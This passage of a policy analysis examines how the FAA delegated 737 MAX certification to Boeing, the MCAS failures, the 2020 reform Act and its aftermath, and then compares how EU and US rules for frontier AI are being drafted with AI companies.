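The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS for itself. By 2016 the plans it had delegated included those for the flight controls and stabiliser, which covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA engineer who recommended delegating that review told the OIG he had not known that MCAS had become more powerful.

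The percentages are easy to misread because they count plans, whatever their importance, and leave out decisions that the FAA still made itself. Several of those decisions mattered a great deal:

| Decision | Who made it | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Let the MAX do without a modern crew-alerting system | FAA | Boeing's case that fitting one was impractical and expensive |
| Make MCAS more powerful | Boeing's managers | Engineers' advice; the chief project engineer did not know that it used one sensor or could activate repeatedly |
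| Remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | FAA | The belief that MCAS was still the weaker version |
| Delegate the approval of MCAS | FAA | A safety review by an engineer with the same outdated belief |
| Require no simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737 | FAA | An incomplete account of MCAS |
| Certify the aircraft on 8 March 2017 | FAA | Findings by Boeing's representatives and the FAA's own reviews |

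FAA officials made the decisions on the manual and on training that left pilots unaware of MCAS. A rule against delegation would not have changed who made them.

### Pressure on Boeing's representatives

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who replied, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House investigators. The figures measure perceptions, and representatives with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Even so, 39% is high for people whose job was to judge their employer's work impartially.

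Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the OIG's second investigation documented cases in which Boeing managers pressed for a finding of compliance without allowing enough time for a review. The FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020. Boeing replied that it took all such allegations "very seriously" and corrected problems where necessary (*Lawmakers Probing Boeing 737 Max Seek Safety Agency's Employee Survey Records*, Claims Journal, 2020).

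The FAA had known about the conflict of interest for years. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million over a series of compliance failures and promised that the two most senior people in its ODA would not advocate for the company. The settlement shows that the FAA could enforce its rules, but $12 million was small for a company that had made more than $80 billion in gross profit from 2010 to 2015.

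The House staff identified four instances in the MAX programme in which representatives failed to act in the FAA's interest. Not all of these instances broke the rules, because the representatives often had no duty to tell the FAA what they knew. They asked the right questions about the single sensor and about repeated activation, but only inside Boeing. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed that a firm must tell the regulator whenever managers overrule its compliance staff. This requirement would have addressed part of the problem if it also covered concerns that colleagues dismissed.

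### Commercial pressure

Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so that requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million. Managers made avoiding simulator training a design objective. In 2013 they rejected an engineer's request for a computed airspeed indicator, partly because it might have jeopardised that objective.

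This money gave Boeing a clear motive to play down MCAS, and the minutes of the June 2013 meeting link that motive to what employees did. Other evidence of commercial pressure is less relevant. Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the 737 factory, warned in June 2018 that rushed production was causing defects and asked his manager to consider halting production. His warning was serious, but the dangerous features of MCAS were already in the approved design, so even a perfectly built aircraft would have had them.

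Commercial pressure also cannot explain the failure by itself. Every manufacturer wants to finish on time and sell aircraft, and certification exists partly to keep those goals from determining what counts as safe.

### Concealment and the criminal case

Boeing withheld the ten-second test result and its revised hazard assessments, two of the most important facts. Another analysis identified the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic, but Boeing treated that analysis as an internal document. It judged the risk acceptable because such a failure was extremely remote. Under section 25.1309, however, rarity would not have made the risk acceptable if one failed sensor could cause a catastrophe.

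The FAA's lawyers and managers have emphasised this explanation. Steven Bradbury, the Transportation Department's general counsel, told the OIG that certification depends on "complete, candid information from manufacturers". An FAA review after the Lion Air crash also concluded that an independent reader of Boeing's safety assessment could not have fully understood MCAS.

Boeing did not conceal everything, however. FAA test pilots learned of the low-speed version in the summer of 2016, and Boeing mentioned it in briefings to other FAA staff while minimising its importance. Some of Boeing's own managers also had not put all the facts together, which limited how clearly the company could disclose them. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told House investigators that when he approved the redesign he did not know about the single sensor, the repeated activations or the ten-second test.

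In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA group that decided on pilot training. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the group about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and prosecutors deferred the case. Forkner was the only individual they charged, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. He was charged with defrauding airlines, so the verdict did not determine whether Boeing had told the FAA enough.

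In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December. Prosecutors then agreed to drop the case under a new deal with Boeing worth about $1.1 billion. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, over the objections of many victims' relatives. Boeing's admission remains good evidence that its employees deceived the FAA, but no court has tried the company or examined its senior managers' part in the deception.

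Boeing has said little in public about the specific findings. It told Insurance Journal (2020) that it was committed to transparency with the FAA throughout certification and had made "robust improvements" to the flight controls. When the OIG published its second report, Boeing said in a statement carried by ASDNews (2021) that it had strengthened its safety practices and was introducing a company-wide safety management system. Neither statement addresses the charge that Boeing withheld the test result.

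### Too much delegation, or too little understanding

According to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*, companies have routinely performed more than 90% of the certification work on large aircraft for several decades. The FAA therefore did not delegate an unusual share of the work on the MAX. Flying in the United States became safer during much of that time, and American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. A high level of delegation cannot by itself explain why one model crashed twice.

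This record is weaker support for delegation than it appears, because a good average can coexist with poor handling of rare, new systems. Authorities also had to ground the 787, another ODA aircraft, in 2013 after battery fires. The FAA's mistake on the MAX was to delegate MCAS before it understood what the system did, contrary to the purpose of ODA.

Retaining approval of MCAS, rather than delegating it to Boeing, would have helped only if the FAA had also asked more questions. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify which changes from the previous 737 were significant, and Boeing did not list MCAS among them. FAA engineers did not question Boeing in detail until January 2019, and several said that was when they first fully understood the system. They evidently could understand it once they had the facts, so the same meetings three years earlier might have exposed the flaw, whether the FAA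 or Boeing gave the final approval.

A shortage of FAA experts made such meetings less likely. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, counted 45 people in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. Only 24 were engineers, and 6 of those were senior. Boeing had about 1,500 authorised representatives, or more than 60 for each FAA engineer. The OIG counted a similar number of staff in the office, 42 in 2020 and 47 in 2021.

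The review found that the FAA had too few specialists on the new design, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The agency's limited involvement left it unable to assess Boeing's work on MCAS properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) summarised the problem as a lack of expertise.

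The most important gap seems to have been in information rather than skill. An FAA engineer did not need rare skills to see why a system that could move the stabiliser four times as far as before deserved another look. The FAA's own test pilots knew about the change, but the engineers reviewing the safety assessment did not. More staff would have helped only if the two groups had talked to each other.

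### Rules on crew response and old designs

In its second report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Department of Transportation OIG found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process dealt poorly with new technology in existing models. Two senior Republicans on the House committee drew a similar lesson from the first report, saying in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737* that the FAA had followed its process but relied on assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate.

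The 737 MAX design met section 25.1309 only if pilots responded quickly enough to prevent a catastrophe. The legal requirement was sound, but the guidance and tests that Boeing and the FAA used to apply it were weak. The House staff took the design's compliance for granted when they treated the crash of a "compliant" aircraft as proof that the regulatory system was broken.

The four-second figure was a poor guide to a real emergency. A false sensor reading set off several warnings at once, and the crews had to work out which one mattered while an unfamiliar system moved the stabiliser. Evidence from representative crews would have been better than an assumed number, but such evidence needs to be protected from the manufacturer's influence. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times when the agency was deciding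 whether the MAX could fly again.

The other disputed rule lets a manufacturer certify a new version of an old aircraft by amending the original certificate. Boeing had first certified the 737 in 1967, and the FAA's review of the MAX concentrated on what had changed. The Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process (2020), which the transportation secretary appointed after the crashes, asked a range of experts whether a new certificate would have made the MAX safer, and all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because an amended certificate excused the MAX from many rules adopted since 1967.

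Both sides are partly right. A new certificate would probably have required a modern crew-alerting system, which might have reduced the pilots' confusion. But Boeing could still have designed MCAS to rely on one sensor, assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, and withheld the test that cast doubt on that assumption. The Joint Authorities Technical Review made the more useful criticism that reviewing only the parts that change can miss how a small change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew. MCAS was a small piece of software, but it was dangerous because of how it interacted with a sensor, the stabiliser and pilots who were surprised by it.

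### The charge of capture

MCAS is weaker evidence of capture than the House staff suggest. The FAA engineers who reviewed it did not knowingly favour Boeing over passengers, because they did not know what the system could do. The staff's better evidence is that FAA managers sided with Boeing over FAA specialists who objected to the protection of rudder cables on the MAX and to lightning protection on the 787. The managers knew of the objections, so ignorance does not explain their decisions. To prove capture, though, investigators would also have to show that Boeing's influence caused the decisions and that the specialists were right about the risk.

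In a survey for the FAA in early 2020, 56% of respondents in its aircraft certification service thought that outside influence on the agency was too great and was affecting safety, and 54% thought that the agency delegated inappropriately. They answered after two crashes and a year of criticism, which probably made them more negative, but they knew the agency's daily work better than outside investigators did.

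For joint rule-writing, the most troubling part of the case is the history of ODA. Manufacturers advised the FAA on how much certification work to delegate to them, even though more delegation would save them time and money and the agency was short of staff to check their advice. Their technical knowledge was a good reason to consult them on how to test a flight-control system, but a much weaker reason to let them help decide how closely the FAA should supervise their employees.

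## Safeguards for a regulator's independence, tested after the crashes

A regulator is independent if it can reach a judgement that a firm dislikes and then enforce it. Regular meetings with the firm's engineers do not remove that ability, and keeping them at a distance does not create it. The FAA had full legal power to refuse the 737 MAX a certificate, but its engineers did not know enough about MCAS to see a reason to use it. Legal power therefore has to come with:

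- expertise of the regulator's own, so that its staff can tell a good technical argument from a bad one;
- access to information that the firm would rather keep;
- protection for the people who make the judgements, including company employees who act for the regulator;
- decisions that the regulator keeps for itself;
- scrutiny by outsiders, who may notice when the other protections fail.

In December 2020 Congress tried to strengthen all of these with the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020).

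### What the 2020 Act changed

A disclosure rule is meant to stop manufacturers from withholding information as Boeing did. A manufacturer that wants a type certificate for a large aeroplane must tell the FAA about any system that moves the controls without a command from the crew, any failure it expects to be hazardous or catastrophic, and any poor handling that it corrects with software. It must also submit the related safety assessments and report later changes that would materially alter them. The flight manual must describe systems that act without a command. MCAS fell into all three categories that must be disclosed, so under this rule Boeing would have had to tell the FAA about it without being asked.

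The penalties are weaker than the duty they enforce. A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Ten maximum fines would total $10 million, while Boeing stood to lose $200 million or more to Southwest over simulator training. Congress addressed this motive more directly by banning rebates tied to pilot training, according to *Division V*, a summary by the Office of Senator Cantwell. Someone who knowingly makes a false statement to the FAA on a manufacturer's behalf can lose their airline pilot's licence, but this penalty does not apply to someone who only stays silent.

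Congress still allows the FAA to delegate the finding of compliance for critical features. Where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, however, the FAA must first validate the assumptions about how people will behave. This requirement addresses Boeing's assumption that pilots would react to a false activation within four seconds. But the rule exempts tasks that the FAA considers routine, and MCAS might have looked routine to an engineer who knew only the original version. The limit on delegation therefore depends on the disclosure rule working. The Act also repealed the 2018 requirement for full delegation.

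Since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new "unit member", a company employee who acts on its behalf, at companies that design aircraft, engines or parts. It can withdraw its approval at any time, which restores the control over individuals that it lost under ODA. The FAA must also assign advisers to the unit members at makers of large aeroplanes. Neither the company nor the FAA may stop unit members from talking to FAA staff, so they can take technical doubts to the agency, which Boeing's representatives did not do with their doubts about MCAS. But unit members are only required to report interference, and those reports go first to an office of the company.

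To protect unit members from pressure, Congress made it illegal for a supervisor at a maker of large aeroplanes to interfere with their work. Interference means either "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as threats or harassment, or giving unit members other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. The FAA would find it hard to penalise a manager who quietly passed a unit member over for promotion.

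Several smaller changes deal with influence inside the agency and its shortage of experts:

| Change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Specialists from the FAA and other federal agencies advise on each new large aeroplane, and the FAA answers every recommendation in writing | Too few experts on new designs |
| Senior FAA officials disclose private contacts with a company while a certification decision is under appeal | Managers siding with Boeing over their own specialists |
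| FAA supervisors may not oversee a former employer for a year, and companies must wait two years before using their former FAA overseers as representatives | The revolving door |
| FAA staff no longer receive bonuses for meeting manufacturers' schedules | Commercial pressure within the agency |
| An advisory committee with industry members loses its power to set goals for the FAA's certification staff | Manufacturers shaping their own supervision |
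| Congress authorises $27 million a year for technical staff from 2021 to 2023 | Competition with industry for engineers |

The change to the advisory committee is the most relevant to joint rule-writing. It let manufacturers keep advising the FAA on technical questions but ended their influence over how the agency measures its own performance.

Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's ODA by a panel of 24. Unions had six seats, the FAA five, airlines four, other companies with ODAs four, NASA two, independent engineers two, and a lawyer one. A recommendation needed 18 votes, so seven members could block one. The ODA companies would have needed allies, such as the airlines, to do so. A finding needed only ten votes, so a large minority could formally record a problem. The panel could inspect unredacted company documents and had to publish dissents.

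### What the reviews found

The FAA had 30 days to convene the panel but took more than two years. In February 2024, it published the panel's report, *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and drew on seven surveys and over 250 interviews. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

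Boeing had reorganised its ODA to give unit members more distance from the managers whose designs they judged. The panel thought this reduced the opportunities for retaliation but did not remove them, because managers could still influence salaries and who would be furloughed first. Some engineers had formally been given new supervisors but still answered to their old ones. Ordinary company supervisors also took part in the yearly audits of unit members' work for the FAA. The panel asked Boeing for measurements showing that the changes worked, but Boeing supplied none.

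FAA staff also told the panel that agency managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either. The panel gave no details of these cases, so outsiders cannot judge who was right on the engineering. The finding is serious nonetheless, because it suggests that a practice House investigators had criticised in 2020 was still possible. One panel member managed the FAA's office for overseeing Boeing, so the panel was not a wholly external check on the agency, which makes its criticism of FAA management more credible. In *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

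On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier. Workers at Boeing's Renton factory had opened the plug to repair damaged rivets. A photograph taken after they closed it shows bolts missing in three places.

The accident helps show whether reserving decisions for the regulator is enough. It offers little evidence about design approval, since the fault lay in how Boeing built the aircraft. The FAA had issued every MAX airworthiness certificate itself since November 2019, so the FAA, not Boeing's ODA, had cleared this aircraft to fly. Taking back the final check did not help because inspectors did not find the missing bolts at that stage.

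The inspector general's office reported in *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) that the FAA had carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when its policy required only 54. But inspectors largely chose what to look at and rarely worked outside the first shift on weekdays. Final assembly of the 737 alone involves more than 2,400 processes, and the FAA kept no full list of those it had checked. Boeing itself disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 violations on record for those years. Self-reporting is useful, but it made the FAA's knowledge of the factory depend heavily on what Boeing noticed and chose to report.

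The new protections for unit members were also slow to work. Boeing had reported 34 allegations of undue pressure. The FAA had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been open for more than 454 days on average. Boeing had begun to notify the FAA of allegations within a week, down from almost six months, but it often left out details the agency needed to judge them.

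AIN's *DOT IG Audit* (2024) reported that the FAA accepted all 16 recommendations from the Transportation Department's inspector general. More recent reviews suggest uneven progress. According to Hoodline (2026), the same office examined a fault in April 2026 that can send oil smoke into MAX cockpits after a bird strike, and found that the FAA had largely followed its policies but left gaps in how it assessed the risk. Behm (2026) testified to Congress in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* that 33% of inspector positions were vacant in the FAA office that oversees United Airlines, though that office does not supervise Boeing.

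The GAO has found similar gaps in newer fields. AIN (2026) reported that two FAA certification branches were eight electric-propulsion specialists short in July 2025, although officials told the auditors that this was not slowing their work. The GAO had also found that officials had not assessed what resources they needed for Amendment 64, a rewrite of the small-aeroplane rules that leaves much of the technical detail to consensus standards. The FAA had done so by September 2024.

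### Returning the final check to Boeing

FAA managers first asked to give Boeing back its power to issue airworthiness certificates in August 2023, five months before the door-plug accident. The official who drafted the request had seen "a steady improvement" in quality. The DOT Office of Inspector General ran a regression on the same official's data and found that the average number of problems per 737 inspection had risen by 0.091 a month since December 2020, or nearly three more per aircraft by July 2023. Inspectors may have become more thorough, so the trend does not prove that quality fell, but it does not support the claim that quality had improved. The managers also did not know about the open investigations into undue pressure, and the FAA could not produce any criteria for deciding when to return the authority.

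The request lapsed after the accident. The next attempt was more careful. In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. From 29 September, Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Earlier that month, the FAA had said it would seek $3.1 million in fines from Boeing over alleged violations, including some involving the door plug, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*.

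Alternating weeks made a sensible trial because Boeing's unit members and the FAA's inspectors checked aircraft from the same production lines, so the FAA could see whether Boeing's members reported far fewer problems. The FAA found comparable results over eight months and returned the authority in full on 20 July 2026. Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the FAA had by then also raised its limit on MAX production from 38 aircraft a month to 47.

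A trial of this size can compare common defects but not rare ones. Suppose Boeing built 40 MAX aircraft a month for eight months and certified half of them, or 160, and none of those had a hidden defect as serious as missing bolts. By the rule of 3/n, the FAA could be 95% confident only that the rate of such defects was below about 1 in 53 aircraft. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing results, so they may have been more careful than they will be in five years. The FAA's announcement gave no figures and no threshold for withdrawing the authority again, although the inspector general's office had recommended specific and measurable criteria for returning it.

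The strongest reason for the decision is that it frees FAA inspectors to work earlier in the production process. An inspector can see that bolts are missing before workers install the cabin wall, but probably not when the finished aircraft is awaiting delivery. The effect on safety therefore depends on whether the FAA moves those inspectors to the factory floor and whether they make better choices about what to examine.

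The FAA has kept more of the work of design approval. In August 2026 it approved the MAX 7, the smallest version, after almost a decade. The FAA (2026) stated that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, safety assessments and assumptions about crews. It also required changes to the flight-control software, the crew alerts and the engine anti-ice system. This is the best available evidence that the agency can now enforce judgements that delay Boeing and cost it money. The scrutiny also contributed to airlines waiting years for an aircraft they had ordered, although Boeing's own design problems caused part of the delay.

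### Safeguards for writing rules together

Most of these reforms govern how the FAA checks products. A firm that helps write a standard can influence it without pressuring an inspector, so joint drafting needs its own safeguards.

**Published comments and responses** would let outsiders see who asked for a change, what evidence they gave and how the drafters replied. EASA has to publish these only for formal proposals. The ED-324 committee could publish the comments from its ballots along with the commenters' employers. If each of the 1,800 comments on the first ballot took 20 minutes to prepare, the work would take 600 hours, or 15 weeks for one person. A bigger drawback is that engineers may raise problems by telephone instead of admitting them in writing. The 2020 Act partly addresses this in its rule for appeals, which requires officials to record the date, subject and participants of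 private contacts. A regulator could apply the same rule to talks about a draft and still keep trade secrets out of the record.

**Public-interest seats** go further than public comment, because commenters cannot take part in the negotiation. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed "tripartism," in which a public-interest group joins the regulator and the firm as a third party. The group would see all the information the regulator has, take part in their negotiations, and have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. Other groups could compete to replace it, so a firm that won over one group would risk facing a less friendly successor.

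The scheme was designed mainly for enforcement, but the first two rights would suit a standards committee well. The panel that reviewed Boeing's ODA already worked partly this way. Pilots' and factory workers' unions had seats and access to unredacted records, and members from outside government signed nondisclosure agreements. Confidentiality is therefore a weak reason for keeping passengers' or pilots' representatives out of the ED-324 committee.

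Money is a more serious obstacle. Two specialists at $150,000 a year each would cost $300,000, about 1% of what Congress authorised annually for the FAA's technical staff. A government could afford that, but most passenger groups could not. Manufacturers would gain influence over the specialists if they paid them directly, so the money should come from public funds or a levy that the firms do not control. A badly chosen group could also do harm. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that a zealous one might destroy useful cooperation between regulator and firm. A seat with a right to see evidence and publish a dissent would carry less of this risk than one with a veto.

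Conflict-of-interest rules can exclude people or only make them declare their interests, and the Act does both. Its waiting periods restrict who may supervise a former employer or lobby a former office, while members of the expert panel only had to disclose financial interests in aircraft manufacturing. Exclusion does more harm where experts are scarce. An engineer who leaves Boeing for a supervisory post at the FAA knows better than almost anyone where to look for problems at Boeing, but cannot oversee the company for a year. Banning people with a stake in the outcome from a standards committee would remove most of those who understand avionics. It makes more sense to have ordinary members disclose their interests and to bar them only from chairing the discussion of a method their own employer proposed. The committee might then have to accept a chair who knew less about the subject.

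A regulator's veto over a draft rule is stronger when the regulator has a good alternative to that draft. Congress told the FAA to update its engine and propeller standards for electric aircraft by May 2027. Legis1 reported that the work stalled because the advisory committee due to do it was effectively shut down in August 2025. The FAA could depend less on committees by keeping its own short draft of the most important clauses, such as how much error to tolerate, though its engineers would spend time on drafts it might never use.

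A veto can also fail within the agency if managers overrule specialists in private. The expert panel recommended that FAA managers consult the team overseeing Boeing before settling a disputed point. When adopting a standard, the agency could publish its specialists' objections with its decision. This would slow some decisions and might embarrass managers who had good reasons to disagree, but they could publish those reasons too.

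**Review by a second authority** has the clearest precedent. EASA relied largely on the FAA's work when it approved the original MAX in 2017. After the crashes, it refused to do so again and carried out its own assessment, which covered MCAS and the rest of the flight controls. It cleared the aircraft in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA. Its clearance added permission for crews to silence a false stall warning by cutting its power, and a ban on using the autopilot for certain high-precision approaches. EASA also pressed Boeing to add a third source of angle-of-attack data, calculated from other sensors.

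Some of this later became American policy. A law that Congress passed in 2022 set deadlines, starting when the larger MAX 10 was approved, for fitting the whole MAX fleet with the third source of data and a way to switch off false stall warnings. The FAA approved the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, and Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reported that the approval triggered new safety requirements across the fleet. A second regulator therefore found improvements worth making after the first had finished its review, and Boeing had to heed the second regulator to keep the European market.

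The check is weaker when both authorities depend on the same material. Suppose that a set of draft standards contains 100 unsafe clauses, and that the FAA and EASA would each miss 30 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9. But suppose that neither can detect 20 of the flaws because both rely on test data from the same committee. Each then misses 10 of the remaining 80, or one in eight, and the number that both miss is

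20 + 80 × (1/8)² ≈ 21

The second review now catches 9 of the flaws the first one missed, instead of 21. It would help more for EASA and the FAA to test ED-324 / ARP6983 on different systems with their own data than for both to reread the same text.

Separate reviews are expensive, and two sets of tests are harder for a start-up to afford than for Boeing. A foreign authority may also have its own biases. EASA oversees Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, so strict conditions on a Boeing aircraft could benefit European industry as well as passengers. EASA's conditions on the MAX are easy to defend because engineers can check the reasons for them. If a foreign authority didn't publish its reasons, a manufacturer could dismiss any stricter finding as protectionism, and the public would have no good way to tell whether the manufacturer was right.

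## How rules for frontier AI are being written with the companies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them and know far more about them than any government does. Lawmakers in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington have therefore turned to the companies for help with the rules, as aviation authorities did with manufacturers, but they have divided the four powers of regulation differently. Aviation authorities share the work on the method with manufacturers but decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision often left to the company in frontier AI.

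The table covers four arrangements that existed in late 2026. SB 53 is a California law on transparency, CAISI is the US government's centre for testing AI models, and the White House accord is a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026.

| Arrangement | Acceptable risk | Technical method | Finding compliance | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Company, for risks that the Code names | Independent experts, advised by companies and others | Company reports; Commission can review | Commission |
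| California's SB 53 | Company, within the law's definition of catastrophe | Company | Company | State attorney general |
| CAISI agreements | Nobody | CAISI and the company | Nobody; CAISI reports what it finds | None |
| White House accord | Company | Company | Company and outside auditors | None |

### The EU's Code of Practice

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and to have a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties for the few providers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. These providers must evaluate and secure the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to meet these requirements. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies that detail, so its role is roughly that of a means of compliance in aviation.

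The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code. Most were academics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They began in September 2024, published three drafts and finished on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline in the Act. More than 1,000 participants could comment, including model providers, smaller companies, copyright holders and civil society groups.

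This is a looser arrangement than the aviation committees, because neither the regulator's staff nor the companies' engineers wrote the text. The Commission could refuse the Code, and the Act allowed it to impose common rules if the Code fell short, but it had little time to act. It approved the Code on 1 August 2025, 22 days after publication and one day before the duties on providers took effect, in an opinion described in CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

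For the most advanced models, the Code sets out a sequence of work:

1. The company writes a safety and security framework that explains how it will assess and limit systemic risks.
2. It identifies the risks of a particular model. Four are compulsory for everyone: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation.
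3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be.
4. It compares the result with acceptance criteria that it has defined itself, usually as levels of dangerous capability.
5. It puts the evidence in a Model Report, which it must prepare before placing the model on the market and then keep up to date, as the law firm Jones Day (2025) explained.

The fourth step lets companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, a power that US agencies are not allowed to give a standards committee. The Commission can challenge a company's criteria, but the Code sets no numerical limit like aviation's one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, because nobody knows how to calculate the probability that a model will help someone build a weapon. As a result, companies that sign the Code can accept different amounts of risk.

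The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators unless a company's model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception is realistic while there are few evaluators, but it also gives companies less reason to help the field grow.

### Who had the chairs' attention

Model providers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs. Other participants mainly took part through written comments and large online meetings, where they could vote for one another's questions. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in *Coded for privileged access* (2025) that the workshops gave large technology companies a structural advantage.

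The Commission has defended the process by pointing to the number of participants and the independence of the chairs. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, did not help that defence when she urged companies to sign the Code. She said it was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "Stakeholders" could include the critics, but she was appealing to model providers.

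Some of the inequality comes from the law. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office may invite providers to help draw up a code, while civil society groups and academics "may support the process". Separate workshops were also useful because only a provider can tell the chairs whether a proposed test is feasible on its systems. They are harder to justify for deciding which risks belong in the Code, because providers have no special knowledge of that question and a clear interest in a short list.

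The list of risks that every provider of an advanced model must assess became shorter during drafting. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination, but the third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks to consider. The final version tells providers to consider fundamental rights when they identify risks, but discrimination is not one of the four risks they must assess. The number of commitments on safety and security fell from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final text, though the chairs merged several, so the count alone is a poor measure of how strict the Code is.

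Providers gained from the narrower list, and they had access to the people who narrowed it. The chairs also had a legal reason to narrow it, because the Act limits systemic risk to harms specific to the most capable models, and much smaller systems can discriminate too. Without a record of what companies said in the workshops, an outsider cannot tell whether the companies' influence or the legal reason decided the change, so it does not meet the tests for capture set out earlier.

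### What a signature is worth

The Code has three separately written chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, and the safety and security chapter is only for providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Signing is voluntary. Providers that sign can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55, but a provider that opts out of a chapter can't rely on the Code for the duties that chapter covers, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

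The Commission also promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) offers them more predictability and less administrative work. A provider that refuses to sign must show compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so an easier route to compliance is valuable.

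Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Meta's refusal to sign is some evidence that the Code did not simply give industry what it wanted. The evidence is limited because the Code could have suited most large providers and still displeased Meta. Meta was then the leading American publisher of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so its compliance costs differed from those of a company that keeps its models on its own servers.

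### The committee for high-risk AI

The Code is meant to serve until European standards for general-purpose models exist. A committee is already writing standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up this committee, JTC 21, in 2021, and the Commission formally requested the standards in May 2023. Companies that follow the finished standards will be legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act, a stronger benefit than signatories of the Code receive.

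Corporate Europe Observatory found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies, while 9% represented civil society. Almost a quarter of the company representatives came from American firms, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google.

These are counts of people, but national standards bodies cast the votes. A Microsoft engineer in a national delegation can shape the text and that country's position but cannot vote on Microsoft's behalf. The imbalance matters most during drafting, when someone has to propose text. The committee missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the standards, and the delay became a main argument for postponing the Act's high-risk rules.

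JTC 21 has one safeguard that the aviation committee lacks. EU law recognises and helps to fund organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests in standards work. The European Trade Union Confederation and the consumer group ANEC can therefore attend meetings and comment before the public consultation, although they cannot vote and are far outnumbered.

### How company policies became California law

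Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, committing itself to stronger safeguards as its models gained more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish one.

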